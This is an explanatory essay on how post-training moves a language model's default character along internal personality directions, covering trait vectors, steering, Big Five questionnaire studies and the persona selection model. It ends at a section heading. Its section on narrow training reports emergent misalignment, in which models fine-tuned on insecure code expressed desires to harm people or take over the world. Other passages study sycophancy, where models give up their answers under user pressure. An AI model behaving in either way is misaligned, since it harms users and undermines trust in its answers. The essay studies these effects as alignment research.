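# How post-training moves a language model's default character along internal personality directions

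## Base models, assistants and trait directions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers train one in two broad phases. The first, pretraining on an enormous body of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and can write in the style of many writers and characters. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers often label this post-trained model "instruct" or "chat". It can still write as a pirate or a sullen teenager on request. By default, it writes as a character called the Assistant, which users tend to describe in words they would use for a person, such as patient, warm and hard to upset.

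Researchers can also look for such traits inside the network. At every point in a text, the model holds a long list of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers track how strongly its writing expresses a trait such as warmth or anxiety. Researchers can use these trait directions to ask whether a model's default output (what it writes when nobody has asked for a trait or character) moves along them when post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and whether the directions existed beforehand. Post-training may pick out a character that the base model could already represent (the selection account), or add representations or connections that the base model lacked (the construction account). Both accounts could be partly right, and the answer could differ from trait to trait.

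### From base model to assistant

A pretraining example is a stretch of text, such as a paragraph from a web page, and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to each token that comes next. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the result by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009, which resembled leftover text from a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, completed the same words with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

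Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from example conversations. One of them might pair the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" with an answer that recommends a regular bedtime, no caffeine in the evening and a dark, quiet room. After SFT, a fixed sequence of tokens is enough to make the model answer in what Lambert calls "a more defined, assistant persona". The model therefore already has some sort of character before any training that relies on comparing answers.

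Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. Lambert gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply begins "You'll be fine" and tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one begins "That sounds really stressful" and gives similar advice. If annotators mark the warm reply as better, the pair becomes a training example in which the replies differ mostly in manner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on many such pairs to give any answer a single score. They then have the language model write answers and adjust it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, using a formula given in a later section. Both methods treat the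 whole answer as the unit of training and, unlike SFT, give the model evidence of what to avoid as well as what to produce.

The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a prompt might ask for 17 × 24. The model writes out its working, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. The tone of the solution doesn't affect the reward, so RLVR probably puts less direct pressure on personality than the other stages do, though it could have side effects.

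In practice, developers vary the order of these stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies several models whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. OLMo 2 7B follows the standard sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B goes from SFT to reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. In one branch of OLMo 3 7B, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. Researchers can use these checkpoints to investigate at which stage a trait moved, instead of only comparing the base model with the final one.

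### The Big Five

Most work on trait directions takes its traits from the Big Five. Psychologists found these broad dimensions of human personality by factor analysis, a statistical method for working out which descriptions of people tend to go together. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for novelty, conscientiousness covers order and reliability, and extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness. Agreeableness and neuroticism need a closer look because researchers have reported that preference-trained assistants are high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism.

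Each broad trait divides into "aspects", which divide into narrower "facets". *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) describes agreeableness as a tendency towards altruism and cooperation, motivated by keeping the peace between people. One of its two aspects, politeness, is the tendency to respect others, follow social norms and hold back aggression. The other, compassion, is emotional concern for others. People can have one without much of the other. In games about dividing money, with 560 participants in total, politeness was independently associated with prosocial choices across every game, but compassion was not.

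The NEO-PI-R, a standard 240-item questionnaire, divides agreeableness into six facets, which *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* lists as trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. *Modeling human temperament and character on the basis of combined theoretical approaches* describes straightforwardness as being frank rather than manipulative or flattering, and says compliance includes deferring to others. An assistant that flatters its users and gives way when they are wrong would be high on compliance and low on straightforwardness, and a single score for agreeableness would hide that difference.

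Neuroticism is a general tendency towards negative emotional states such as sadness, anxiety and anger, as opposed to calm and contentment. That is the definition in *Gray matter structures associated with neuroticism*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies. Many questionnaires score the same dimension from the other end and call it emotional stability. It has six facets:

- anxiety;
- hostility, the tendency to feel anger, frustration and bitterness;
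- depression;
- self-consciousness, or proneness to shame and embarrassment;
- impulsiveness, the tendency to act on urges and to have trouble controlling them;
- vulnerability, or difficulty in coping with stress.

Butler, Turiano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neuroticism facets and mortality risk in adulthood* that two people can get the same overall neuroticism score from very different facet scores. Similarly, a drop in a model's "neuroticism" after training could mean that its text has become less worried, less irritable, or both.

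Questionnaires measure these traits with short statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a common 50-item version, "I sympathize with others' feelings" counts towards agreeableness and "I insult people" counts against it. Similarly, "I am relaxed most of the time" counts towards emotional stability and "I get stressed out easily" counts against it. Researchers often give these items to language models too.

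### From activations to a trait direction

Each token enters a stack of layers as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h below. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and text with different properties tends to produce activations in different parts of that space.

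Finding a trait direction means finding which way the points shift when the text expresses more of the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to do it that needs only the name of a trait and a description. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the same pipeline to the Big Five, taking each end of each trait separately. For every one of the ten poles, a strong language model first wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts, a system prompt being a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. For compassion, to invent an example, one might tell the model to put other people's feelings first and its partner might tell the model to look after its own interests. The strong model also wrote forty questions likely to bring the trait out, of which half served for extraction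 and half for later testing. The model under study then answered the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers recorded its activations. Averaging over each set of answers and subtracting gives the direction:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

where h₊ stands for activations from answers under the eliciting prompts and h₋ for those under the suppressing prompts.

Both sets answer the same questions in the same language, so the subtraction largely cancels whatever they have in common. This leaves the trait, along with any other differences between the two sets, such as length or vocabulary.

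A direction also can't be broader than the description used to define it. Feng and colleagues define the "nervous" pole of neuroticism as anxious, emotionally reactive, sensitive to stress and watchful for threats. This covers anxiety and vulnerability well but hardly includes hostility or impulsiveness, so a model might move far away from the nervous pole without becoming any less irritable.

A vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added. Feng and colleagues added each vector at five different layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Alibaba, and had another language model score how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The average score was 50.5 at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. The difference between layers 5 and 20 was larger for carelessness, which scored 3.6 at layer 5 and 84.4 at layer 20.

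Difference of means is the most common method, but a direction can also be found by regression. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in the 50-item questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They fitted a linear regression to predict each trait score from the activations that the character descriptions produce, and used the regression weights as the trait's direction. This method uses the degree of a trait, whereas difference of means uses only whether the trait is present or absent.

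Llama 3.3 70B is a post-trained model, as are Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models in which Anthropic demonstrated its method. We cannot tell from directions in these models alone whether the corresponding base models had them. To find out, researchers have to extract directions from the base model too, or transfer directions between the two models.

### Projection, cosine similarity and steering

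Given a direction v, the projection of an activation h measures how far h lies along it:

projection = h·v / |v|

Here h·v is the dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) and |v| is the length of v. To compare two directions v and w, researchers use cosine similarity, v·w / (|v||w|), which runs from 1 for directions that agree exactly, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for opposites. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

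h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes against the trait.

A two-dimensional example shows how these fit together. Suppose two answers under prompts that elicit agreeableness have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two under prompts that suppress it have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 4), with length 5. A new answer, written with no character prompt, has activation (2, 1), so its projection is (2×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 2. This is hard to interpret without the projections of the two means, which are 6.4 for the agreeable set and 1.4 for the disagreeable one. The new answer is 12% of the way from the low mean to the high one. Steering with α = 0.5 moves its activation to (3.5, 3) and raises its projection by 0.5 × 5 to 4.5, which is 62% of the way.

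A projection also discards information. The points (2, 1) and (6, −2) are far apart, but both have a projection of 2 because they differ only at right angles to v. Two models, or two checkpoints of one model, could have the same projection onto a trait direction and differ in everything else. The cosine similarity between (4, 3) and v is 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction, while the cosine similarity between (4, −3) and v is 0.

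In real models, trait directions are not perfectly independent. Feng and colleagues describe theirs as approximately orthogonal, meaning that the cosine similarity between different traits is close to 0. Opposite poles of one trait had strongly negative similarity, as expected. But "nervous" and "careless" had a positive similarity, perhaps because the two often occur together in text. Movement along one would therefore partly register as movement along the other.

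One reason to trust a projection as a measure of a trait is that it can predict behaviour. Anthropic gave models system prompts that encouraged bad traits to varying degrees, and found that the "evil" direction became active before the answer began on prompts that led to evil answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projections to build a Big Five score. It adds neutral prompts to the usual positive and negative ones, which helps because a projection alone has no natural zero.

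The other reason is steering, which tests for cause and effect. If adding v makes the text more nervous, then v plays some part in producing nervousness and is not just a by-product. Feng and colleagues found that the score for nervousness rose from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at α = 1 and 96.8 at α = 2. The score for the self-interested pole of agreeableness rose much less, from 7.7 to 20.8 over the same range. They attribute this to safety training, which may be right, but they had no base model to compare with. The direction itself may also be poor, because if the model hardly acts self-interested even when a prompt tells it to, the difference between the two sets of answers will be small.

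Steering can also fail even when a direction is good for detecting a trait. Frising and Balcells found regression directions that cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait. Steering changed which statements about extraversion Llama 3.3 70B chose as fitting its persona, but it had little effect on open-ended answers, and beyond a certain strength the text became gibberish. When the prompt already described an extravert, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried.

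## The agreeable, stable profile and whether questionnaires can show it

A post-trained model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire usually fit an agreeable, calm person. These answers tell us little about post-training unless we compare them with the base model's, so several research groups have given both models the same questionnaire.

### Six pairs and a regression

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six pairs of small models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and a separate questionnaire on self-regulation. Because a language model's answers can vary with the wording of the prompt or by chance, each model answered every item three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its words), giving 27 answers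 per item.

On average, the post-trained models scored higher in openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower in neuroticism. Han and colleagues put the shifts at about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, 0.5 for agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism. These would be big changes. A person who moved up 1.5 standard deviations from the middle of a population would overtake about 43% of it.

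But the three figures seem to come from a different calculation. Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which works backwards from the scores to the type of model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₆z₆

Here p is the probability that a set of scores comes from a post-trained model, each z is one of the six trait scores in standard deviations, and each b is a regression coefficient. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism, which roughly equal the three shifts.

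The coefficient of 0.74 means that one extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplies the odds that a model is post-trained by about 2.1 (e to the power 0.74), if the other five scores stay the same. A coefficient of this kind differs from the distance between the two groups' averages, even in the simplest case of a single trait and two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the averages in that case lie d standard deviations of the combined scores apart, the coefficient is d / (1 − d²/4), so a coefficient of 1.48 corresponds to a gap of about 1.06 standard deviations.

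The link is even looser when several traits are correlated. Suppose post-trained models average one standard deviation higher in openness and half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness, and the two traits correlate at 0.5 within each group. The regression then gives agreeableness a coefficient of zero, because agreeableness adds no information once openness is known.

The plain averages move the same way, so the direction of the finding doesn't depend on any of this. The size does depend on it, so the figures of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 are not reliable as measured shifts. The evidence is weakest for agreeableness, whose coefficient has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44. Post-trained models gave steadier answers than base models on five of the six traits, the exception being agreeableness. Changes in extraversion and conscientiousness were not statistically significant.

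*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models and found a similar pattern. The post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism.

### Four pairs and a second profile

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, report changes in questionnaire points for four more pairs. Base models often fail to write a usable rating, so the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each numbered option as the next token. They did this with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Both models in a pair received the same plain prompt, without the usual conversation formatting.

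The table gives the change in three prosocial scores from base model to post-trained model. Agreeableness comes from the BFI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Benevolence (care for the people around you) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature) come from a questionnaire on human values, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
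| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |

The score rises in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average over all 12. These figures slightly overstate the result, because one of the 11 rises is only 0.003 points and the average mixes two scales of different lengths. The result for agreeableness is clearer, with a rise in all four pairs that averages 0.56 points. Neuroticism is not among the three scores.

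Song and colleagues then measured the same models without asking them to describe themselves. They used Value Portrait (VP), a dataset of 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. The queries come from chatbot conversations, advice columns and forums. In one, someone is unsure about inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

The labels on the replies come from people. The creators of VP had 681 raters say how closely each reply resembled their own thinking, and the raters also filled in personality and values questionnaires. If people with higher agreeableness scores tended to identify with a reply (a correlation of at least 0.30), the reply received an agreeableness tag. To score a language model, the researchers compute how probable it finds the tagged replies:

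score = average over queries of (average over tagged replies of log P(reply | query))

A model with a higher score for agreeableness, relative to its scores for other traits, is one that finds agreeable replies comparatively likely.

If post-training had made the models more prosocial in general, we would expect VP scores to rise along with the questionnaire scores. They rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. The researchers also checked whether the two methods ranked a model's five traits in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.525 for the base models and 0.275 for the post-trained ones, and the correlation did not rise in any of the four pairs. For values, the average hardly changed, from 0.318 to 0.339, and the correlation rose in two pairs and fell in two. A ranking of only five traits is very coarse, so the fall for traits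 may not mean much, but there is no sign that the two methods agree more after post-training.

Post-training did change the VP profiles, and the pattern of change across the ten values was similar from pair to pair (average cosine similarity 0.78). Within each pair, though, this pattern was unrelated to the change on the values questionnaire (average cosine similarity −0.10). So the models' preferences among replies shifted in a common way that the questionnaire didn't show.

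VP has its own problems. The probability of a whole reply depends on its style and vocabulary as well as the attitude it expresses. Replies with the same tag also received scores no more alike than replies grouped at random, so "agreeableness" on VP averages items that don't go together. This could mean that the models have no general disposition of that kind, or that reply probabilities are a poor way to detect one. I lean towards taking VP seriously because it works among people. The questionnaire profiles of raters held out of the analysis predicted which replies those raters identified with, for traits as well as values.

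### Socially desirable answers

People tend to describe themselves in questionnaires in ways that others would approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Almost everyone would rather be kind than rude and calm than anxious, so the bias produces high agreeableness and low neuroticism, the profile in question. Salecha and colleagues (2024) make the same claim about language models in *Large language models show human-like social desirability biases in survey responses*, which Han and colleagues and Song and colleagues cite. Preference training could well strengthen this bias, since training on comparisons that favour warm answers may also favour warm self-descriptions.

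The bias can operate only if a model recognises what an item is about. Song and colleagues tested this by showing models an item and a trait definition and asking whether the item measured the trait. They scored the answers with F1, which combines missed matches and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The average was 0.83 for the BFI and 0.09 for VP. The high BFI score is unsurprising because items such as "has a forgiving nature" nearly name the trait they measure.

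They then rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Has a forgiving nature" became a statement about meeting a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly. If a model has a stable trait, its answers to items about that trait should still resemble one another after the rewording. They measured this resemblance with η², the share of the variation between items that the trait labels explain. Across eight post-trained models, η² for the BFI fell from 0.492 to 0.241, compared with about 0.09 for shuffled labels. Roughly half of the apparent consistency therefore depended on obvious wording. The rewording also brought the questionnaire closer to VP, raising the average rank correlation for traits from 0.264 to 0.462.

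It is less clear that post-training causes this sensitivity to wording. The best evidence for the sceptics' mechanism comes from the values questionnaire, where η² rose after post-training from 0.417 to 0.613 with the original items but stayed flat with the reworded ones. On the BFI, the four pairs showed no consistent pattern.

Conscientiousness is another test of the idea, but the two results don't settle it. Being reliable and hard-working is also desirable, so a general push towards flattering answers should raise conscientiousness too. Serapio-García and colleagues found higher conscientiousness in post-trained Llama 2 and Mixtral. Han and colleagues found no significant change, and their estimate was negative (−0.61), although a regression coefficient can fail to show a rise in the plain average, as in the openness example above.

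### Self-reports and behaviour

A favourable self-description would be less of a concern if it matched the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues tested whether it does in 12 post-trained models, using tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer. The researchers then present the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and record whether the answer changes.

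Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, about the rate expected by chance. Larger models matched the predictions somewhat more often. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of all associations, significant or not, ran in the predicted direction, and it was the only model clearly above chance.

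The researchers also told models to adopt an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, with regression coefficients between about 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the persona's wording, but sycophancy hardly changed, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32.

This is a real gap, but the tests can't show whether post-training changed behaviour, because all 12 models had already been post-trained. Han and colleagues also found that post-trained models give steadier self-reports, which leaves less variation for any task to correlate with. If every assistant scored 4.5 on a trait, the scores could not predict differences in behaviour between them, even if post-training had raised them all from 3.

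Sycophancy is also an awkward test of agreeableness, because it fits one facet of the trait, compliance, but not another, straightforwardness. An agreeable persona that leaves sycophancy unchanged is therefore not necessarily superficial.

Serapio-García and colleagues found a closer match between questionnaire scores and writing. They prompted models to take on different levels of each trait, had them write social media posts, and used a separate tool to estimate personality from the posts. The prompts that changed questionnaire scores also changed the personality the tool inferred. A persona can apparently change a model's self-description and writing style while leaving many of its decisions unchanged.

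### Can a base model fill in a questionnaire?

Every before-and-after comparison needs a meaningful "before", and the early evidence on this was bad. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model a 300-item personality questionnaire 1,250 times, combining 50 short biographies with five versions of the instructions and five answer formats. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the items for one trait rise and fall together:

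α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. Alpha approaches 1 when the items move together and is near 0 when they are unrelated. For the three sizes of post-trained Llama 2, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. For the corresponding base models, 14 of the 15 values lay between 0.00 and 0.07, and the last was −0.63. The base models' scores on this questionnaire were also uncorrelated with their scores for the same traits on the BFI. PaLM 62B, a base model from Google, failed in a different way: on each BFI trait, the middle half of its 1,250 scores were identical.

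A mid-scale score from a base model may have nothing to do with personality. Suppose the model answers "agree", worth 4 points, to every BFI item. Four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-scored ("starts quarrels with others" is one), so a 4 on those becomes a 2, and the average is 3.1. Neuroticism averages 3.25 for the same reason. If post-training then teaches the model to respond to the items' content and describe itself favourably, its agreeableness score rises and its neuroticism score falls. A researcher would record the familiar shift, even though the base model's answers didn't measure either trait.

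A mid-scale score could also mean that the base model's probabilities blend those of many possible writers, since an item such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" gives it little reason to assume any particular speaker. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item separately, so no earlier answer tied the model to one writer. On this reading, the base model has no single default character to measure, and post-training adds, among other things, a consistent character to answer the items.

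More recent base models also seem to answer better. In the four pairs that Song and colleagues tested, η² for the original BFI items averaged 0.379 before post-training and 0.361 after it. A model that agreed with everything would reach only about 0.04. On average, then, the base models' answers were organised by trait about as well as the assistants', although their η² varied widely, from 0.171 for Gemma3-4B to 0.686 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Han and colleagues found that base models with higher self-reported conscientiousness and agreeableness also reported more self-regulation, as people do. The noise objection is therefore considerably weaker for the newer pairs than for Llama 2 and PaLM, where it is very strong.

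### Behaviour before and after post-training

A behavioural test that includes a base model measures the change directly, without relying on self-description. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) measured how ten small models behaved in structured scenarios and scored each from 0 to 1 on four dimensions. The ten included one matched pair, Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

| Dimension | What it measures | Base | Post-trained |
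|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much answers change with neutral changes of context | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | How often the model gives up an opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | Attention to the relationship when nobody asks for it | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | How well the quality of answers holds up under stress | 0.54 | 0.95 |

In the compliance test, the user argues against the model's opinion over five turns, starting with polite disagreement and ending with a challenge to the model's competence. The post-trained model gave way half the time, and the base model never did. In the resilience test, the sources of stress are overload, contradictory information and false premises.

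None of these dimensions is a Big Five trait, but some resemble facets of one. Higher resilience resembles lower vulnerability, a facet of neuroticism, and giving way to others resembles compliance, a facet of agreeableness. Sociality is closer to warmth, and it barely changed. If we take the scores at face value, post-training made this model steadier and more deferential without making it noticeably warmer.

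The scores may partly reflect ability rather than temperament. Under overload, the base model's output collapsed to 17% of its normal quality, while the post-trained model kept 94%, but the base model may have been unable to handle a long, complicated prompt. Its perfect record under social pressure may have a similar explanation, since a model that doesn't follow an argument can't be persuaded by it. Jeong explains the base model's perfect score on false premises in roughly this way, saying that the model lacks the cooperative disposition that makes engagement possible.

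The base model also needed a different prompt format, and the scoring used automatic rules such as keyword counts, with no human raters. Jeong attributes the differences to RLHF, but they could come from anything Meta did between the two models. A single pair of models can't show which differences would recur in other model families, and Jeong treats the lack of change in sociality as a hypothesis.

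Together with the consistent changes in VP, these results are good evidence that post-training changes more than what models say about themselves. They are much weaker evidence that it makes models agreeable and emotionally stable across their behaviour. The two kinds of evidence also differ on which prosocial tendencies increase.

### From answers to internal change

If a base model and its post-trained version receive exactly the same prompt and reliably answer it differently, the cause must lie in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A questionnaire can therefore establish that post-training changed the computation behind a model's self-description. But several quite different internal changes would raise the agreeableness score:

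- The model's activations lie further along an agreeableness direction in almost everything it writes.
- The model recognises personality items and has learned a favourable way to describe the Assistant.
- The model has learned to use a rating scale, and its answers no longer drift towards the middle.

Rewording the items helps detect the second change, and varying the answer format helps detect the third. Neither can confirm the first, which should be visible even when the conversation has nothing to do with personality, such as when the model explains a recipe or corrects a spreadsheet formula. Testing for the first change means projecting activations from ordinary answers like these onto trait directions.

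A default score also doesn't show how far a prompt can shift a model's character. A base model that averages 3.1 on agreeableness might reach 4.5 if the prompt introduced a kind and patient speaker, or it might be unable to sustain such a character. The default score would rise by the same amount after post-training in either case, but in the first the character was already available, while in the second post-training may have had to build it.

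## The view that post-training selects a character the base model already had

According to the selection account, a kind and patient speaker was already one of the characters the base model could write, and post-training made that speaker the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. Their argument starts from what a network has to learn to predict text.

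### Characters in a text predictor

One example from Marks and colleagues is a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Much the same is true of speeches and forum arguments. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, which they call personas. These include real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction.

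Marks and colleagues do not claim this view as original and credit earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and nostalgebraist in 2025. Writers in this tradition often call the network a simulator and its characters simulacra, to distinguish the two. Being able to write an anxious character does not make a simulator anxious, just as novelists needn't share their characters' moods.

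A base model can already work as a crude assistant. If the text is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model predicts what such a character would write next. According to the persona selection model, it still does this after post-training. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, so characters likely to give the trained answer become more probable and others less so. The post-trained model still has a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation can change which of them appears.

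"Selection" is a slightly misleading word, because Marks and colleagues say that post-training also refines the character. They allow that it teaches new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, which no character in the pretraining text knew. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, places the refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas". "Roughly" is a loose limit, and an account that permits enough refinement is hard to distinguish from the construction account. The view's substantive claim is that the Assistant's traits come mostly from characters the base model had learned. Some evidence from inside models fits this claim. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found continuity between base and post-trained models in trait directions, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found it in representations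 of emotion.

### Why a whole profile should move

In human writing, characters' traits are correlated. A character who speaks gently to a frightened child is probably more likely than average to stay calm in a traffic jam. If post-training works by changing how likely the model is to play each character, rewarding one trait should also shift the traits that usually accompany it, even if nobody grades them.

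A hypothetical base model can write the Assistant's lines as one of three characters. It is then trained on five polite answers. The table shows each character's weight before and after training, along with a calmness score from 0 to 1.

| Character | Weight before | Probability of each polite answer | Weight after | Calmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient teacher | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Blunt engineer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
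| Nervous clerk | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The new weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

new weight = (old weight × p⁵) / (sum of old weight × p⁵ over all characters)

where p is the character's probability of producing each answer. For the teacher, this is 0.2 × 0.6⁵ = 0.0156, divided by a total of 0.0198, which gives 0.78. Expected calmness is the average of the calmness scores, weighted by character. Before training it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56, and afterwards it is 0.76. The model has become calmer although no answer was graded for calm.

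Whether expected calmness rises or falls depends on which characters are polite. If the teacher is instead a worrier with a calmness of 0.3, the same five answers lower expected calmness from 0.44 to 0.29. Human text contains polite people who are anxious and apologise constantly, so the account predicts that training for politeness makes a model calm only if polite characters in the pretraining text are, on balance, calm.

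Pure reweighting also limits how far the default can move. In the original example, expected calmness can approach 0.9 but never exceed it, because no character is calmer than the teacher. Reweighting alone could not explain a model whose default was calmer than any character it could previously write.

This view could explain why preference-trained assistants are both agreeable and low in neuroticism. But that combination by itself is weak evidence for the view, because preference training may reward calm directly. A warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation is usually also calm, and annotators could be responding to either quality. A better test is to train a model on something narrow and then look for changes in behaviour that the training didn't target.

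### Evidence from narrow training

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that malicious people are more likely than conscientious ones to slip security holes into a stranger's program, so the training gives malicious characters more weight.

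In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The only obvious connection between the bird names and the number of states is that a writer from that period would have used both.

The effect can also be benign. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on safety examples written from one of four ethical outlooks. Even when the examples came from a narrow area, the models behaved more safely in other areas and endorsed other beliefs typical of that outlook. This training is closer to ordinary post-training than fine-tuning on insecure code is, since developers normally train on good answers.

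Inoculation prompting offers a more discriminating test. Researchers keep the insecure answers but change the users' messages so that they ask for insecure code, and the broad misalignment largely disappears. On the persona selection model, this is because writing bad code on request shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. The result counts against any theory that the bad answers cause the misalignment by themselves. However, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the technique's developers offer another explanation, which needs no inference about character. They suggest that an explicit request makes the bad answer less surprising, so training changes the model less.

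### Does the account fit any result?

In the forum discussion of the post, one commenter objected that most of this evidence would have seemed to support the account whatever the results had been. If training on insecure code had not produced a malicious model, a defender could have said that the model had correctly inferred an incompetent but well-meaning programmer, because most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly taught but otherwise decent. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance, which are harder to fit to the results afterward.

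One of the authors replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness. In each example, a user asked for a few missing lines of code and the answer contained a vulnerability, often for no apparent reason. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples included an unrequested command that opens a file's permissions to everyone. The commenter disagreed, saying programmers do this all the time to make error messages go away.

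The author's second reply was that the account only requires malicious behaviour to become more common than it was before training, which can happen even if most insecure code still comes from careless people. For example, suppose 2% of characters are malicious and 98% are careless, and that a malicious character has a 50% chance of writing a given piece of insecure code, compared with 10% for a careless one. After a single example, the malicious share more than quadruples to about 9%, while the careless share is still about 91%.

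This answers the point about base rates but exposes another weakness. After five examples, the same calculation gives the malicious characters a 98% probability, and real fine-tuning uses many more examples. Yet the author notes that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models. Successive examples may add less evidence than the formula assumes, because they resemble one another. Even so, the account seems to predict the direction of a change much better than its size.

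The author also conceded that he wouldn't have counted the absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the account. Its presence could still be strong evidence for the account. If the result had a 30% chance under the account and a 1% chance under its rivals, seeing it would favour the account by 30 to 1, while not seeing it would count only slightly against. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether the result really was so unlikely under the rivals. The author says that he and many others changed their minds in favour of personas when the result appeared, which suggests that it did surprise people. The commenter replied that they might have made the opposite result fit just as easily, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

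Other theories could also explain these findings. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that narrow harmful training damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent, more than it moves the model to a malicious character. The bird-name result looks more like a change of character, because the answers remained coherent and agreed with one another about the period.

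### A test across 24 traits

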